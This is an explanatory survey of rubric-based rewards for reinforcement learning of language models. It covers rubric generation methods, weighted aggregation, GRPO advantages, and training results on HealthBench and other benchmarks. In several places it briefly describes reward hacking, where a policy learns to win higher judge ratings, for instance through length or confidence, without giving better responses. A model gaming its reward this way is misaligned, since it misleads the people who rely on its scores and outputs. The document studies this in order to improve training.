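# Automatically generated rubrics as rewards for open-ended tasks, and their limits when users want different things

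## Rubric rewards and the tasks they are for

A rubric reward is a score used to train a language model, based on how fully its response meets a written list of criteria. Developers use these rewards for tasks whose answers a program can't check, such as medical advice, essays, research reports and plans. Usually, one model writes the list, a second decides which criteria a response meets, and developers use the resulting score to train a third. The name comes from the rubrics teachers use to grade student work.

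### Tasks without a checkable answer

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes one or more responses. Some procedure assigns each response a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward ones less probable. Nobody has to supply the right response in advance. The choice of reward matters a great deal, because training pushes the policy towards whatever raises it.

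Mathematics and programming offer an unusually good reward signal. A program can compare the final number with a known answer, or run the code against tests, and return 1 or 0. These verifiable rewards gained prominence with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 showed that a model can learn to produce long chains of reasoning this way. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* attributes the success of these rewards to their reliability. The model being trained has fewer ways to exploit a fixed rule than a learned scorer, so developers can train it for longer and on more data.

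No such rule exists for a care plan, an essay or a trip plan. Two good care plans for the same patient may hardly share a sentence. An essay can fail on accuracy or organisation alone, and a single pass-or-fail mark doesn't show which. A program could check the arithmetic of a trip budget, but not whether the days form a coherent itinerary. Older automatic metrics counted the words a response shared with a reference answer, and Wolfe notes that they tend to match human preferences poorly, because a response can differ from the reference and still be good.

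Developers have mostly filled the gap with a reward model, a separate network trained on human comparisons. People pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and from many such choices the network learns to score any response. This works wherever people can state a preference. But it usually takes tens of thousands of comparisons, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, observed that no one can feasibly summarise the combined effect of so many labels. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, note that reward models also overfit to surface features such as response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases.

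Prompting an existing language model to rate each response from 1 to 10 is cheaper than collecting comparisons. These rubric-free ratings agree well with people's judgments in many settings, but they also have well-known biases, which Wolfe catalogues. Judges tend to favour longer responses and their own writing, they use only a few values of the scale for most ratings, and they struggle with questions they could not have answered themselves. A policy trained against such a judge can learn to get higher ratings without giving better responses (reward hacking).

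### From criteria to a score

A rubric breaks the judgment of a response's overall quality into separate criteria. Each criterion is a statement about the response that is usually either true or false, and its weight is a number for how much it counts. The judge only has to decide which criteria the response meets. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds that the criteria should be independent of one another and that separate evaluators should be able to reproduce each verdict.

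Gunjal and colleagues combine the verdicts into a normalised weighted sum. For a rubric of k criteria, let c_j be 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and let w_j be that criterion's weight. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

If all the weights are positive, the reward is the fraction of the total weight that the response earns, which is between 0 and 1.

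In an invented example, a user asks a model to plan three days in Lisbon for two adults and a seven-year-old, without a car, for under 900 euros. A rubric for this request might look like the one below.

| | Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The itemised costs add up to less than 900 euros | Essential | 1.0 |
| 2 | The plan names a walking route or transit line for every journey | Important | 0.7 |
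| 3 | Each day has an indoor alternative in case of rain | Optional | 0.3 |
| 4 | The plan avoids days with more than three major sights | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The categories and weights are the ones Gunjal and colleagues set by hand. A pitfall is a likely mistake, and they phrase it positively, as something the response avoids, so that steering clear of it earns credit. (Other rubrics give mistakes a negative weight and subtract.)

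Suppose response A keeps to the budget, offers rain alternatives and goes at a gentle pace, but leaves the family to work out the transport. It meets criteria 1, 3 and 4, so it scores (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76. Response B keeps to the budget and gives every tram line, but packs five sights into each day and ignores the weather. It scores 1.7 / 2.9 = 0.59.

When points are added up, credit on one criterion can offset failure on another. A plan that overspends but meets the other three criteria scores 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 and beats response B, which stays within the budget. Yet the instructions Gunjal and colleagues use to generate medical rubrics define an essential criterion as one whose omission makes the response invalid. Adding up points cannot enforce that rule, and some later systems add a veto for critical failures. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards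 from Item Response Theory*, also point out that different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. In the Lisbon rubric, a plan that meets only the budget criterion ties at 0.34 with one that misses the budget but meets criteria 2 and 3.

A judge can also give partial credit. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write long research reports, lets the judge score each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1.

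Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation, because the arithmetic happens outside the judge. With implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric at once, including the category labels, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. This avoids having to choose numerical weights, which are hard to tune, but developers can't see how the judge trades off the criteria. Implicit aggregation also takes less compute. The medical rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* average 7.5 criteria and the policy generates 16 responses per prompt, so explicit aggregation needs about 120 verdicts per prompt, while implicit aggregation needs 16 overall ratings. A rubric can also be used to rank responses. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), the judge compares several responses under a shared rubric and picks a fixed number of winners.

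The verifiable reward is a special case of the weighted sum in which k = 1, w₁ = 1, and a program decides c₁ by comparing the response with the known answer, so r is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubric rewards generalise verifiable ones. The algebra is correct, but verifiable rewards were dependable because a program checked the answer, and a language model's verdict can be wrong or change from one run to the next. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based evaluation, describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. The two can also be combined, as in a method described in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) that supplements each prompt's checklist with verifier programs.

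### From scores to updates

Many rubric studies, *Rubrics as Rewards* among them, turn scores into training updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each receives its reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

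The result, A_i, is the advantage of response i, and it applies equally to every token (word or piece of a word) in the response. The update makes those tokens more probable in that context if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Two mechanisms keep the updates small: clipping, which removes the gain from moving a token's probability too far in one update, and a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model. Earlier algorithms trained a separate network to estimate the expected reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the group average replaces that network's estimate.

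The group also includes two more Lisbon plans. Response C meets all four criteria. Response D has a gentle pace and rain alternatives but exceeds the budget and omits transport. The four responses have a mean reward of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.22.

| Response | Criteria met | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 4 | 0.76 | +0.07 | +0.32 |
| B | 1, 2 | 0.59 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
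| C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | +0.31 | +1.43 |
| D | 3, 4 | 0.41 | −0.28 | −1.27 |

Training pushes the policy strongly towards plans like C, slightly towards A, and away from B and D. It pushes away from B, even though B meets the most heavily weighted criterion, because the other plans in the group scored higher on average. If B had been grouped with three worse plans, training would have pushed the policy towards it.

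A criterion therefore affects what the policy learns only when the responses in a group differ on it. If all four plans had kept to the budget, criterion 1 would have added the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the group mean would have removed it. The total weight in the denominator of the rubric formula also cancels, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) describes a later variant that omits this division, so the total weight matters there.

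### From the classroom to HealthBench

Chen and colleagues borrow from educational assessment the distinction between a holistic rubric, which gives one overall mark, and an analytic rubric, which scores several dimensions separately. They add the atomic rubric, whose items are minimal yes-or-no propositions. Most rubric rewards use atomic rubrics.

Constitutional AI brought written criteria into the training of language models in 2022. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, so they wrote 16 principles instead. In the first stage, a model answered hostile prompts, criticised each answer using a randomly drawn principle, and revised it. The revisions then served as training examples. In the second stage, a model was given two responses and a random principle and chose between them. Under one principle, it had to choose the response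 that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The researchers combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a preference model on them, and used its score as the reward. The principles therefore shaped the policy indirectly, through the preference model, and the same 16 were used for every prompt. Shan and Shao report that by 2024 a method called Rule Based Rewards was using natural-language rules directly as rewards for safe behaviour.

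Detailed checklists written for each prompt became familiar through evaluation, above all through HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It holds 5,000 realistic health conversations between a model and a layperson or clinician. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation that gives points for what a reply should contain and deducts points for what it should not, and a language model grades the replies. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and the rubrics contain 48,562 unique criteria.

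*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. The median summary was graded on 12 criteria, and roughly 30% of all the criteria described content to avoid. About 85% applied to only one conversation, and the rest came from a set of 34 consensus criteria that recur across conversations. The study also compared the verdicts of the judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians' own verdicts on the consensus criteria. Agreement, measured as the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The judge's verdicts are therefore far from error-free, even on criteria that doctors wrote.

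In the same year, Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train models rather than just grade them, and had a model write the rubrics instead of physicians. Commercial developers have also moved toward training with rubrics. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the companies only partly document the practice.

### What the author of a rubric gets to see

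Rubrics differ most in the information available to the person or model writing them. A generic rubric is written without information about the prompt or the user. Gunjal and colleagues tested one with four items that apply to any question: the response is correct, covers the essential parts of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. The last item mentions the user but gives the judge no information about them.

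A prompt-specific rubric is written with the prompt in view, and often a reference answer too, so it can include criteria that a generic list could not. For a question about a patient with severe acidosis, one medical rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* requires a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. The generator in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) works from the instruction alone. It is told to infer what a competent reader would expect, and to keep a criterion only if substantively different good responses could meet it.

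Shan and Shao describe generic and prompt-specific rubrics in terms of probability. A constitution is a distribution over criteria, P(R), and a prompt-specific rubric comes from that distribution conditioned on the prompt x, P(R | x). A user-specific rubric also conditions on the user u, P(R | x, u). The rubric's author may work from a user profile, which is a record of what someone has written, chosen or asked for. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026), models derive personal criteria for writing product reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. Users can also write their own rubrics, as in *iRULER* (2026), a system that gives them feedback as they draft.

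The boundary is not sharp, because a prompt can contain personal facts. The Lisbon request mentions a seven-year-old, so any rubric author who reads it can take the child into account. But the author cannot know whether this child tires after two museums or would happily see six, and criterion 4 applies the same judgment to every family that sends the same prompt. A user-specific rubric might drop that criterion for a family with a tireless child and no plans to return. The remaining weights would then sum to 2.0, response A would fall to 0.65, and response B, with its five sights a day, would rise to 0.85. Because B would now be above the group's new mean of 0.66, the update would make such plans more common instead of rarer.

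## How language models generate the criteria

The simplest way to get a rubric is to show a language model (the generator) the prompt and ask for a list of criteria. Most of the recent methods also give the generator a good answer, a ranked set of answers, search results or the policy's latest attempts.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of about 110,000 prompts and rubrics, and one of its prompts can show how this extra material changes the criteria. In it, a patient who had ankle surgery on 28 May has just had the cast removed and will start physical therapy next week. The patient's right foot turns obviously red whenever both feet are on the floor. It doesn't hurt, and the patient wants to know why it happens.

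### From a reference answer

Generators given only the prompt tend to produce criteria that are generic, invented or unrelated to what responses contain. Li and colleagues call this problem rubric drift and propose a three-stage remedy.

In the first, the generator receives the prompt, a reference answer and a set of principles for good rubrics. It writes 3 to 25 criteria, each weighted from 0 to 10 and testing one thing a judge can check in the text. Its instructions require it to treat the reference answer as authoritative. If that answer contains a safety note or a formatting pattern that wasn't requested in the prompt, the generator has to write a criterion for that too.

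The second stage merges lists of criteria from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because any one model misses some. It combines two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing, and the combined criterion keeps the higher of the two weights.

In the third stage, difficulty evolution, a language model is given two of the highest-scoring answers and writes stricter criteria, ideally ones that the better answer passes and the other fails. These criteria are added to the merged list.

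The resulting rubric for the ankle question has 30 criteria worth 228 points. Most are sensible. For example, the reply should explain that blood pools in the lowered foot (10 points), list the warning signs that need urgent care (10) and say that physical therapy will improve circulation (5). But some near-duplicates remain after the merging. Three criteria, worth 28 points in total, reward the explanation about gravity, and two, worth 19 in total, reward a list of warning signs.

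The last five criteria seem to come from the third stage. They require the exact phrase "dependent rubor", the exact term "vasomotor instability", a heading that reads "What to Expect Next", a numbered list of warnings with bold headings, and a closing disclaimer with the words "I am an AI assistant". The patient's question calls for none of these. The five criteria carry 42 of the 228 points, so a reply that meets none of them can't score above 186/228 = 0.82, even if it explains everything in plain words. A writing rubric in the same dataset requires exactly seven activities and exactly five outcomes, although the user asked only for a list of each.

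The third stage's instructions probably explain the pattern. They rule out subjective wording such as "better flow" and call for concrete checks on points where two good answers differ. Wording and layout are often the easiest of these differences to check. The merging stage compares criteria with the prompt, but it comes too early to catch criteria about wording and layout. The final cleaning targets abnormal lengths and formatting errors.

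Even so, each stage improved training. Li and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on rubrics from successively longer versions of the procedure and tested it on HealthBench and on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark.

| Generation procedure | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked directly | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With a reference answer and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
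| With merging across models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With difficulty evolution | 66.2 | 79.5 |

The stricter criteria brought the largest single gain, 3.9 points on LLMEval-Med, so they help on average even though some are odd. The second row adds the reference answer together with another change, so the reference answer's own contribution is unknown. In a separate test, the team kept the prompts of *Rubrics as Rewards*, whose medical rubrics also draw on reference answers, and regenerated only the rubrics. The HealthBench score after training rose from 47.7 to 62.1.

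### From better and worse responses

A reference answer shows what a good response contains, but not which parts make it good. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the generator two or more ranked responses and asks for criteria that explain the ranking. The generator writes hard rules, which restate explicit requirements in the prompt, and principles, which cover broader qualities such as sound reasoning.

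Suppose the preferred reply to the ankle question explains the pooling of blood and lists the symptoms that would be worrying, while the rejected one gives general advice on recovering from surgery. From this contrast, the generator might write a hard rule that the reply must explain why the foot turns red when it is on the floor, and a principle that its warnings should relate to the symptom the patient describes. If both replies end with a disclaimer, the generator has no reason to mention disclaimers, though it might well mention them if it saw only the better reply.

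The filter checks whether the rubric reproduces the ranking. The same model reads the rubric and judges every pair of responses. If P is the set of pairs, the rubric's accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P}\mathbb{1}[\text{the judgment matches the ranking of } a \text{ and } b]$$

Liu and colleagues discard rubrics with an accuracy below 0.5, and from the rest they keep only the pairs that the model judged correctly. Two responses form only one pair, so the rubric has to rank it correctly. *CDRRM* (2026) applies a similar test after turning each response into a structured profile.

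Such a filter passes or rejects a whole rubric, so a bad criterion can get through if the others are good. It also doesn't check whether the ranking is right. In *OpenRubrics*, two reward models, rather than people, ranked the responses to the science and medical prompts. A rubric can therefore pass by rewarding the same features those models reward, including length or formatting.

Liu and colleagues then train a smaller generator on the surviving rubrics to write new ones from the prompt alone, without seeing any responses. They also train a judge and test the pair on benchmarks that measure how often a model picks the response labelled better. The two 8-billion-parameter models averaged 70.1, compared with 57.7 for the same base model prompted to do both jobs without the training and 61.7 for the best existing reward model of similar size. Because training changed both the generator and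 the judge, the scores don't show how much the criteria themselves improved.

### From retrieved evidence

Ranked responses help only if they contain the relevant facts or the generator already has that knowledge. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that criteria written from a model's own knowledge tend to focus on clarity, coherence and relevance, and miss the specialist details that determine whether an answer is right. Their generator therefore does research before writing any criteria.

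The model searches in several rounds, up to a fixed limit, and bases later queries on what it has already found. It collects facts, structural requirements and common mistakes to learn what a good answer has to get right. It then condenses this evidence into separate criteria of equal weight, up to a maximum number. Some criteria state what a response should include, and others state what it should not claim.

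For the ankle question, a search on complications after immobilisation might produce the criterion that the reply must not claim a lack of pain rules out a blood clot. The RubricHub rubric has no such criterion, and one of its criteria awards 8 points for treating the lack of pain as a good sign that distinguishes the condition from infection.

The claim about drift is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Mei and colleagues support it by citing earlier work. In their main experiments, they train the same 8-billion-parameter model on rubrics from different sources and compare the results, but they don't include a generator with search switched off.

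| Source of the training rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own criteria | 73.2 | 42.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 with search | 73.7 | 43.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemini with search | 71.7 | 41.5 | 75.0 |

Criteria based on search did about as well as the existing ones on the two research benchmarks, and better on MMLU-Pro, an exam of expert knowledge. In the RubricHub experiment, direct generation came last, which supports the weaker claim that outside material of some kind helps.

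Search also changed the form of the rubrics. GPT-5's rubrics averaged 24.4 criteria of about five words each, while the benchmarks' own rubrics averaged 8.9 criteria of about 27 words. Mei and colleagues count 96.4% of the GPT-5 rubrics as verifiable, compared with 2.1% of the benchmarks'. But their measure only checks for a comparison sign followed by a number, not whether the number is correct or whether the question needs it. One GPT-5 criterion, for a question about whether artificial turf causes lung damage, gave credit for stating breathing rates of 40 to 100 litres a minute.

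Longer rubrics are not always better. Increasing the number of criteria per rubric from 5–8 to 40–50 lowered the trained model's average score on expert reasoning from 72.8 to 69.0 but raised it on research tasks from 48.7 to 50.6. The paper describes the improvement on research tasks as steady, but the score dipped to 45.4 at 15–25 criteria.

Instead of searching the web, the generator in *RubricRAG* (2026) can search other queries that already have detailed rubrics. *RubricRAG* also compared human-written rubrics at several levels of detail and found that those written for the specific query were the most accurate at identifying the better response.

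### For each pair of responses

A rubric written in advance may still miss the difference that matters between two particular responses. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, write a new one for every pair. The judge model first lists the main differences between the responses, and its instructions tell it not to start by imagining an ideal answer. It then turns those differences into weighted criteria, guided by a fixed document called the meta-rubric, which sets out general principles, priorities and unacceptable failures. Finally, it compares the two responses on each criterion and gives a verdict v from −2 (the first is much worse) to 2 (much better). The score of response i against response j is the weighted average

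$$s_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Two good replies to the ankle question might list the same warning signs. The first gives the cause in its opening sentence. The second gives it only in the third paragraph, but also describes what physical therapy will change. The judge no longer needs a criterion for warning signs, because the replies don't differ on them. It might write one criterion for giving the cause early, with weight 3 and verdict +1, and one for explaining the therapy, with weight 2 and verdict −2. The score is (3 − 4)/5 = −0.2, a slight win for the second reply.

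The judge evaluates each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a contradiction counts as a tie. No filter compares the criteria with a known preference, but Jia and colleagues did use preference labels to improve the meta-rubric. They searched automatically over edits to it and scored each version by how often its judgments matched human choices on about 2,000 pairs.

They then removed parts of the system and measured how often it still chose the preferred response, using RewardBench v2 and real users' votes from the Chinese-language part of PPE Preference.

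| Version | RewardBench v2 | PPE Preference (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| No separate step for listing differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Original meta-rubric, before the search | 85.4 | 74.6 |

Writing criteria without seeing the responses lowered scores by 4.5 and 6.8 points. Going back to the original meta-rubric lowered them slightly more, by 5.3 and 7.7 points. Much of the benefit of tailoring criteria to each pair therefore depends on a single meta-rubric that is the same for every user.

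In training, the system compares each response with one randomly chosen member of its group and adds the results of any automatic checks. A policy trained this way averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for one trained with a conventional reward model. The method takes a lot of compute. The judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of each training step's time. The scores within a group are also not fully comparable, because each response has its own list of criteria.

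### During training

Rubrics written before training have a further weakness, which grows as training succeeds. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, and these become rarer as the policy improves. If each response meets a criterion with probability p, all G responses in a group receive the same verdict with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If each response has probability p of meeting a criterion, the chance that all eight responses meet it is under 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.9, and 92% when p is 0.99. As p approaches 1, the criterion provides almost no further training signal because the policy already meets it.

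The criteria on which replies still differ then gain influence, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose eight replies to the ankle question earn the same points on everything except the phrase "dependent rubor", which four of them contain. The rewards differ by only 10/228, or about 0.04, yet the advantages are +1 and −1. The update therefore reinforces the phrase as strongly as it would reinforce the warning signs if half the replies had omitted them.

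Fixed criteria can also miss qualities that appear only during training. In an example from Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. Two responses get full marks, although one usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid.

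Rezaei and colleagues keep the initial rubric and add to it at every training step. They pair eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. A generator lists differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Each criterion must be based on something in the responses, not on the generator's own knowledge. They then remove duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria per prompt. The additions improved results by up to 8% over training on the initial human-written rubrics alone.

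A short proof motivates the method. Suppose the true reward U is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, and the rubric's reward R includes only some of them. The gradients g_U and g_R, the directions in which each reward would push the policy π, differ only through the missing criteria. Because every verdict is 0 or 1, those criteria can contribute at most their total weight, so

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

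where w_I holds the weights of the missing criteria. Adding one of them lowers the bound. Adding a criterion that isn't part of the true reward, such as the demand for "dependent rubor", introduces an error that the proof doesn't consider. The proof also assumes that each prompt has one true set of criteria, whoever sends it.

*DR Tulu* likewise keeps its initial criteria and adds new ones based on differences between current responses. It chooses which additions to keep by how much their scores vary within a group. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RARE* that this selection can discard criteria that are still useful. Their method replaces a criterion only when every response in the group gets full marks on it. The generator replaces up to a set number of these criteria with new ones that check for remaining differences, and the judge rescores the same responses before the policy update.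 The method keeps criteria that every response fails, since the policy may still have to learn to meet them.

In the ankle example, once all eight replies list the warning signs, a new criterion might give full marks to a reply that doesn't repeat a warning. The reward then no longer depends on listing the warning signs, so the policy could in principle stop listing them. However, Tian and colleagues report that replies still largely met earlier requirements.

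They tested the method on video scripts with a 4-billion-parameter model, using twelve fixed measures of quality that played no part in training.

| Rubric used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 63.7 |
| Fixed, written for each prompt | 72.0 |
| Fixed, shared by all prompts for one type of video | 72.8 |
| Adapted version of the *DR Tulu* method | 70.4 |
| Replacements that reward a desired quality | 74.0 |
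| Replacements that reward the absence of an observed flaw | 75.8 |

The shared fixed rubric did slightly better than the fixed rubrics written for each prompt, so more specific criteria don't always help. The *DR Tulu* method did worse than both, but this is weak evidence of how well it works on research reports, which it was designed for. GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and also graded the final scripts, which could favour the method that used them, although blind comparisons by people also supported the gains.

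The success of criteria about flaws seems to conflict with *RubricHub*, where adding criteria that deduct points lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attributed the drop to the judge's low accuracy in grading such criteria. The format may explain part of the difference, because in *RARE* a response earns points by avoiding the flaw, so the judge never has to mark a bad property as "met".

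The policy can also write the new criteria itself. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to answer and to write rubrics. For each prompt, the model produces eight responses and four candidate rubrics. A frozen copy of the original model rejects criteria that are wrong, redundant or unsupported. The policy then earns a reward for criteria that pass this check, for criteria that distinguish between the responses, and for rubrics whose scores correlate with those from the other candidates. Guan and colleagues point out that these signals are needed together because a criterion can distinguish between responses and still encode an unsupported requirement. However, all four rubrics and the checker come from versions of the same model, so the safeguards are not very independent and would miss a blind spot those versions share.

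The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 56.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 52.9 for fixed rubrics. Updating the rubric during training is evidently not enough by itself, since updated criteria from a separate, untrained generator averaged only 53.2, and at 14 billion parameters they were no better than fixed ones.

Mei and colleagues also had the policy research and write its own rubrics over several rounds, and found a limit to how many rounds helped. An 8-billion-parameter model reached its best MMLU-Pro score, 78.0, after three rounds. When they deliberately kept training a 30-billion-parameter model, its score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round. In the third round, the share of its rewards at or near 0 or 1 had risen from 5% to 20%, and they propose stopping when that share rises sharply.

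### What the generators know about the user

The table lists what each generator receives in addition to the prompt, and whatever comes closest to information about the person who sent it.

| Source | Input besides the prompt | Check on the criteria | Closest thing to information about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Reference answers and principles for good rubrics | Merging across models | Details in the prompt |
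| Liu and colleagues | Ranked responses (when creating training data) | The rubric must reproduce the ranking | Preferences of other people or of reward models |
| Mei and colleagues | Search results | Criteria must come from the evidence | Details in the prompt |
| Jia and colleagues | Two responses and the meta-rubric | Judging in both orders | A guess at the user's goals |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Current and control responses, existing rubric | Removal of duplicates | Initial criteria by human annotators |
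| *DR Tulu* | Differences between current responses | Variation in scores | Details in the prompt |
| Tian and colleagues | Current responses, their scores, existing rubric | Only criteria with full marks may change | Details in the prompt |
| Guan and colleagues | Current responses, fixed and past criteria | Validity, separation and agreement | Details in the prompt |

In the notation of the previous section, these methods all condition the rubric on the prompt x and some further material z, giving P(R | x, z), but none receives a profile of the user u. The generator therefore treats a retired nurse and a worried teenager the same when they send the same question about a red foot, even though the nurse might welcome the term "dependent rubor" and the teenager might prefer a reply without it.

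Jia and colleagues come closest to asking about the user, instructing the judge to state the user's intent and "possible deep goals or hidden motivations". But the judge sees only the conversation, so it can only guess what someone who writes such a message usually wants. They also adapt the meta-rubric to domains where preferences vary widely. This raised agreement with the Chinese votes from 80.9% to 82.3%, but the adaptation is the same for every user in a domain.

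Contrastive generation would need the least change to produce rubrics for an individual user. If the rankings came from that user's choices, the generator would produce rubrics to explain the user's preferences, and the filter would discard rubrics that contradicted them. In *OpenRubrics* the rankings don't come from the individual user, so the filter can discard a rubric that describes exactly what that user wants.

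## Training experiments with rubric rewards

Criteria written without knowledge of the user can still describe what nearly everyone who sends a prompt needs, such as a safe dose or an answer to every part of the question. Training experiments measure how much rewards based on these criteria improve a policy. Researchers usually train copies of one model on the same prompts, change only the source of the reward, and compare the copies on prompts not used in training.

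### Medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI ran an early experiment in training with rubric rewards, which appeared in 2025 and then at the ICLR conference in 2026. They collected 20,166 medical prompts and 20,625 science prompts. Using reference answers, GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics. The models were instructed to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, but most rubrics had close to 7.

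The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The simplest reward was the judge's rating from 1 to 10, given without a rubric. For the second reward, the judge also saw the reference answer. The other three rewards used rubrics. One used the four-item generic rubric, and two used the prompt-specific rubrics, one with explicit aggregation and the other with implicit aggregation.

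Implicit aggregation of prompt-specific rubrics did best overall. Its relative improvement over the rubric-free rating was up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA gain is smaller but harder to dismiss, because a script checks the chosen option against the answer key and a language model is used only when the script can't find an option.

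The generic rubric did worse than the prompt-specific ones, and the question about severe acidosis shows why. The standard formula gives a bicarbonate requirement of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 over the first four hours, because rapid correction is risky. A response that recommends all 780 could pass the generic criterion "contains correct information" if the judge checks only the arithmetic. The prompt-specific criterion states the figure of 150, so the judge only has to look for it. A generic rubric with four equally weighted items also allows only five different rewards, so many of the 16 responses in a group will tie, and GRPO treats tied responses as equally good.

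But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specificity, because the prompt-specific rubrics also included information from the reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues came closer to isolating it in a second experiment, where they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
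|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, no reward | 20.4% |
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Adding a reference answer to the overall rating added 7.8 points, and a rubric written without one added 8.1. Using both added 12.0, well below the sum of the separate gains. A rubric and a good answer appear to give the judge much of the same information, although turning the answer into criteria still added 4.2 points over showing it to the judge whole.

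The paper says that even the weakest rubric variant "significantly surpasses" rewards based on comparison with a reference, but its table shows a gap of 0.3 points and no confidence intervals. Other results suggest that this gap is well within the noise. Rubrics that o3-mini wrote using reference answers led to a score of 35.9% in one table and 37.2% in another that seems to describe the same setup. This 1.3-point difference is also larger than the lead of model-written rubrics over human-written ones, so the two kinds are best regarded as equal here.

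The same caution applies to the tests of rubric design. The policy scored 37.2% with complete rubrics and the same without the pitfall criteria. Removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Covering a broad range of criteria seems to have mattered more than weighting them carefully.

Rubrics also helped with weaker judges, but by varying amounts. In a separate comparison on medical data, switching from overall ratings to rubrics raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter one. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it rose from 25.3% to 27.9%.

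The most serious weakness is that GPT-4o-mini judged responses both during training and in the main HealthBench evaluation. If it scores long or confident answers too highly, training would make such answers more common and inflate the HealthBench score. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench differ from the training criteria, which limits the problem, but the same small model applies both. The evidence on reward hacking includes a later audit of GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

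### Checklists drawn from instructions

Many requests include criteria for the response. For example, a request for a 200-word summary in Spanish that mentions the budget includes three. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned 130,000 requests from real chatbot conversations into checklists of such criteria.

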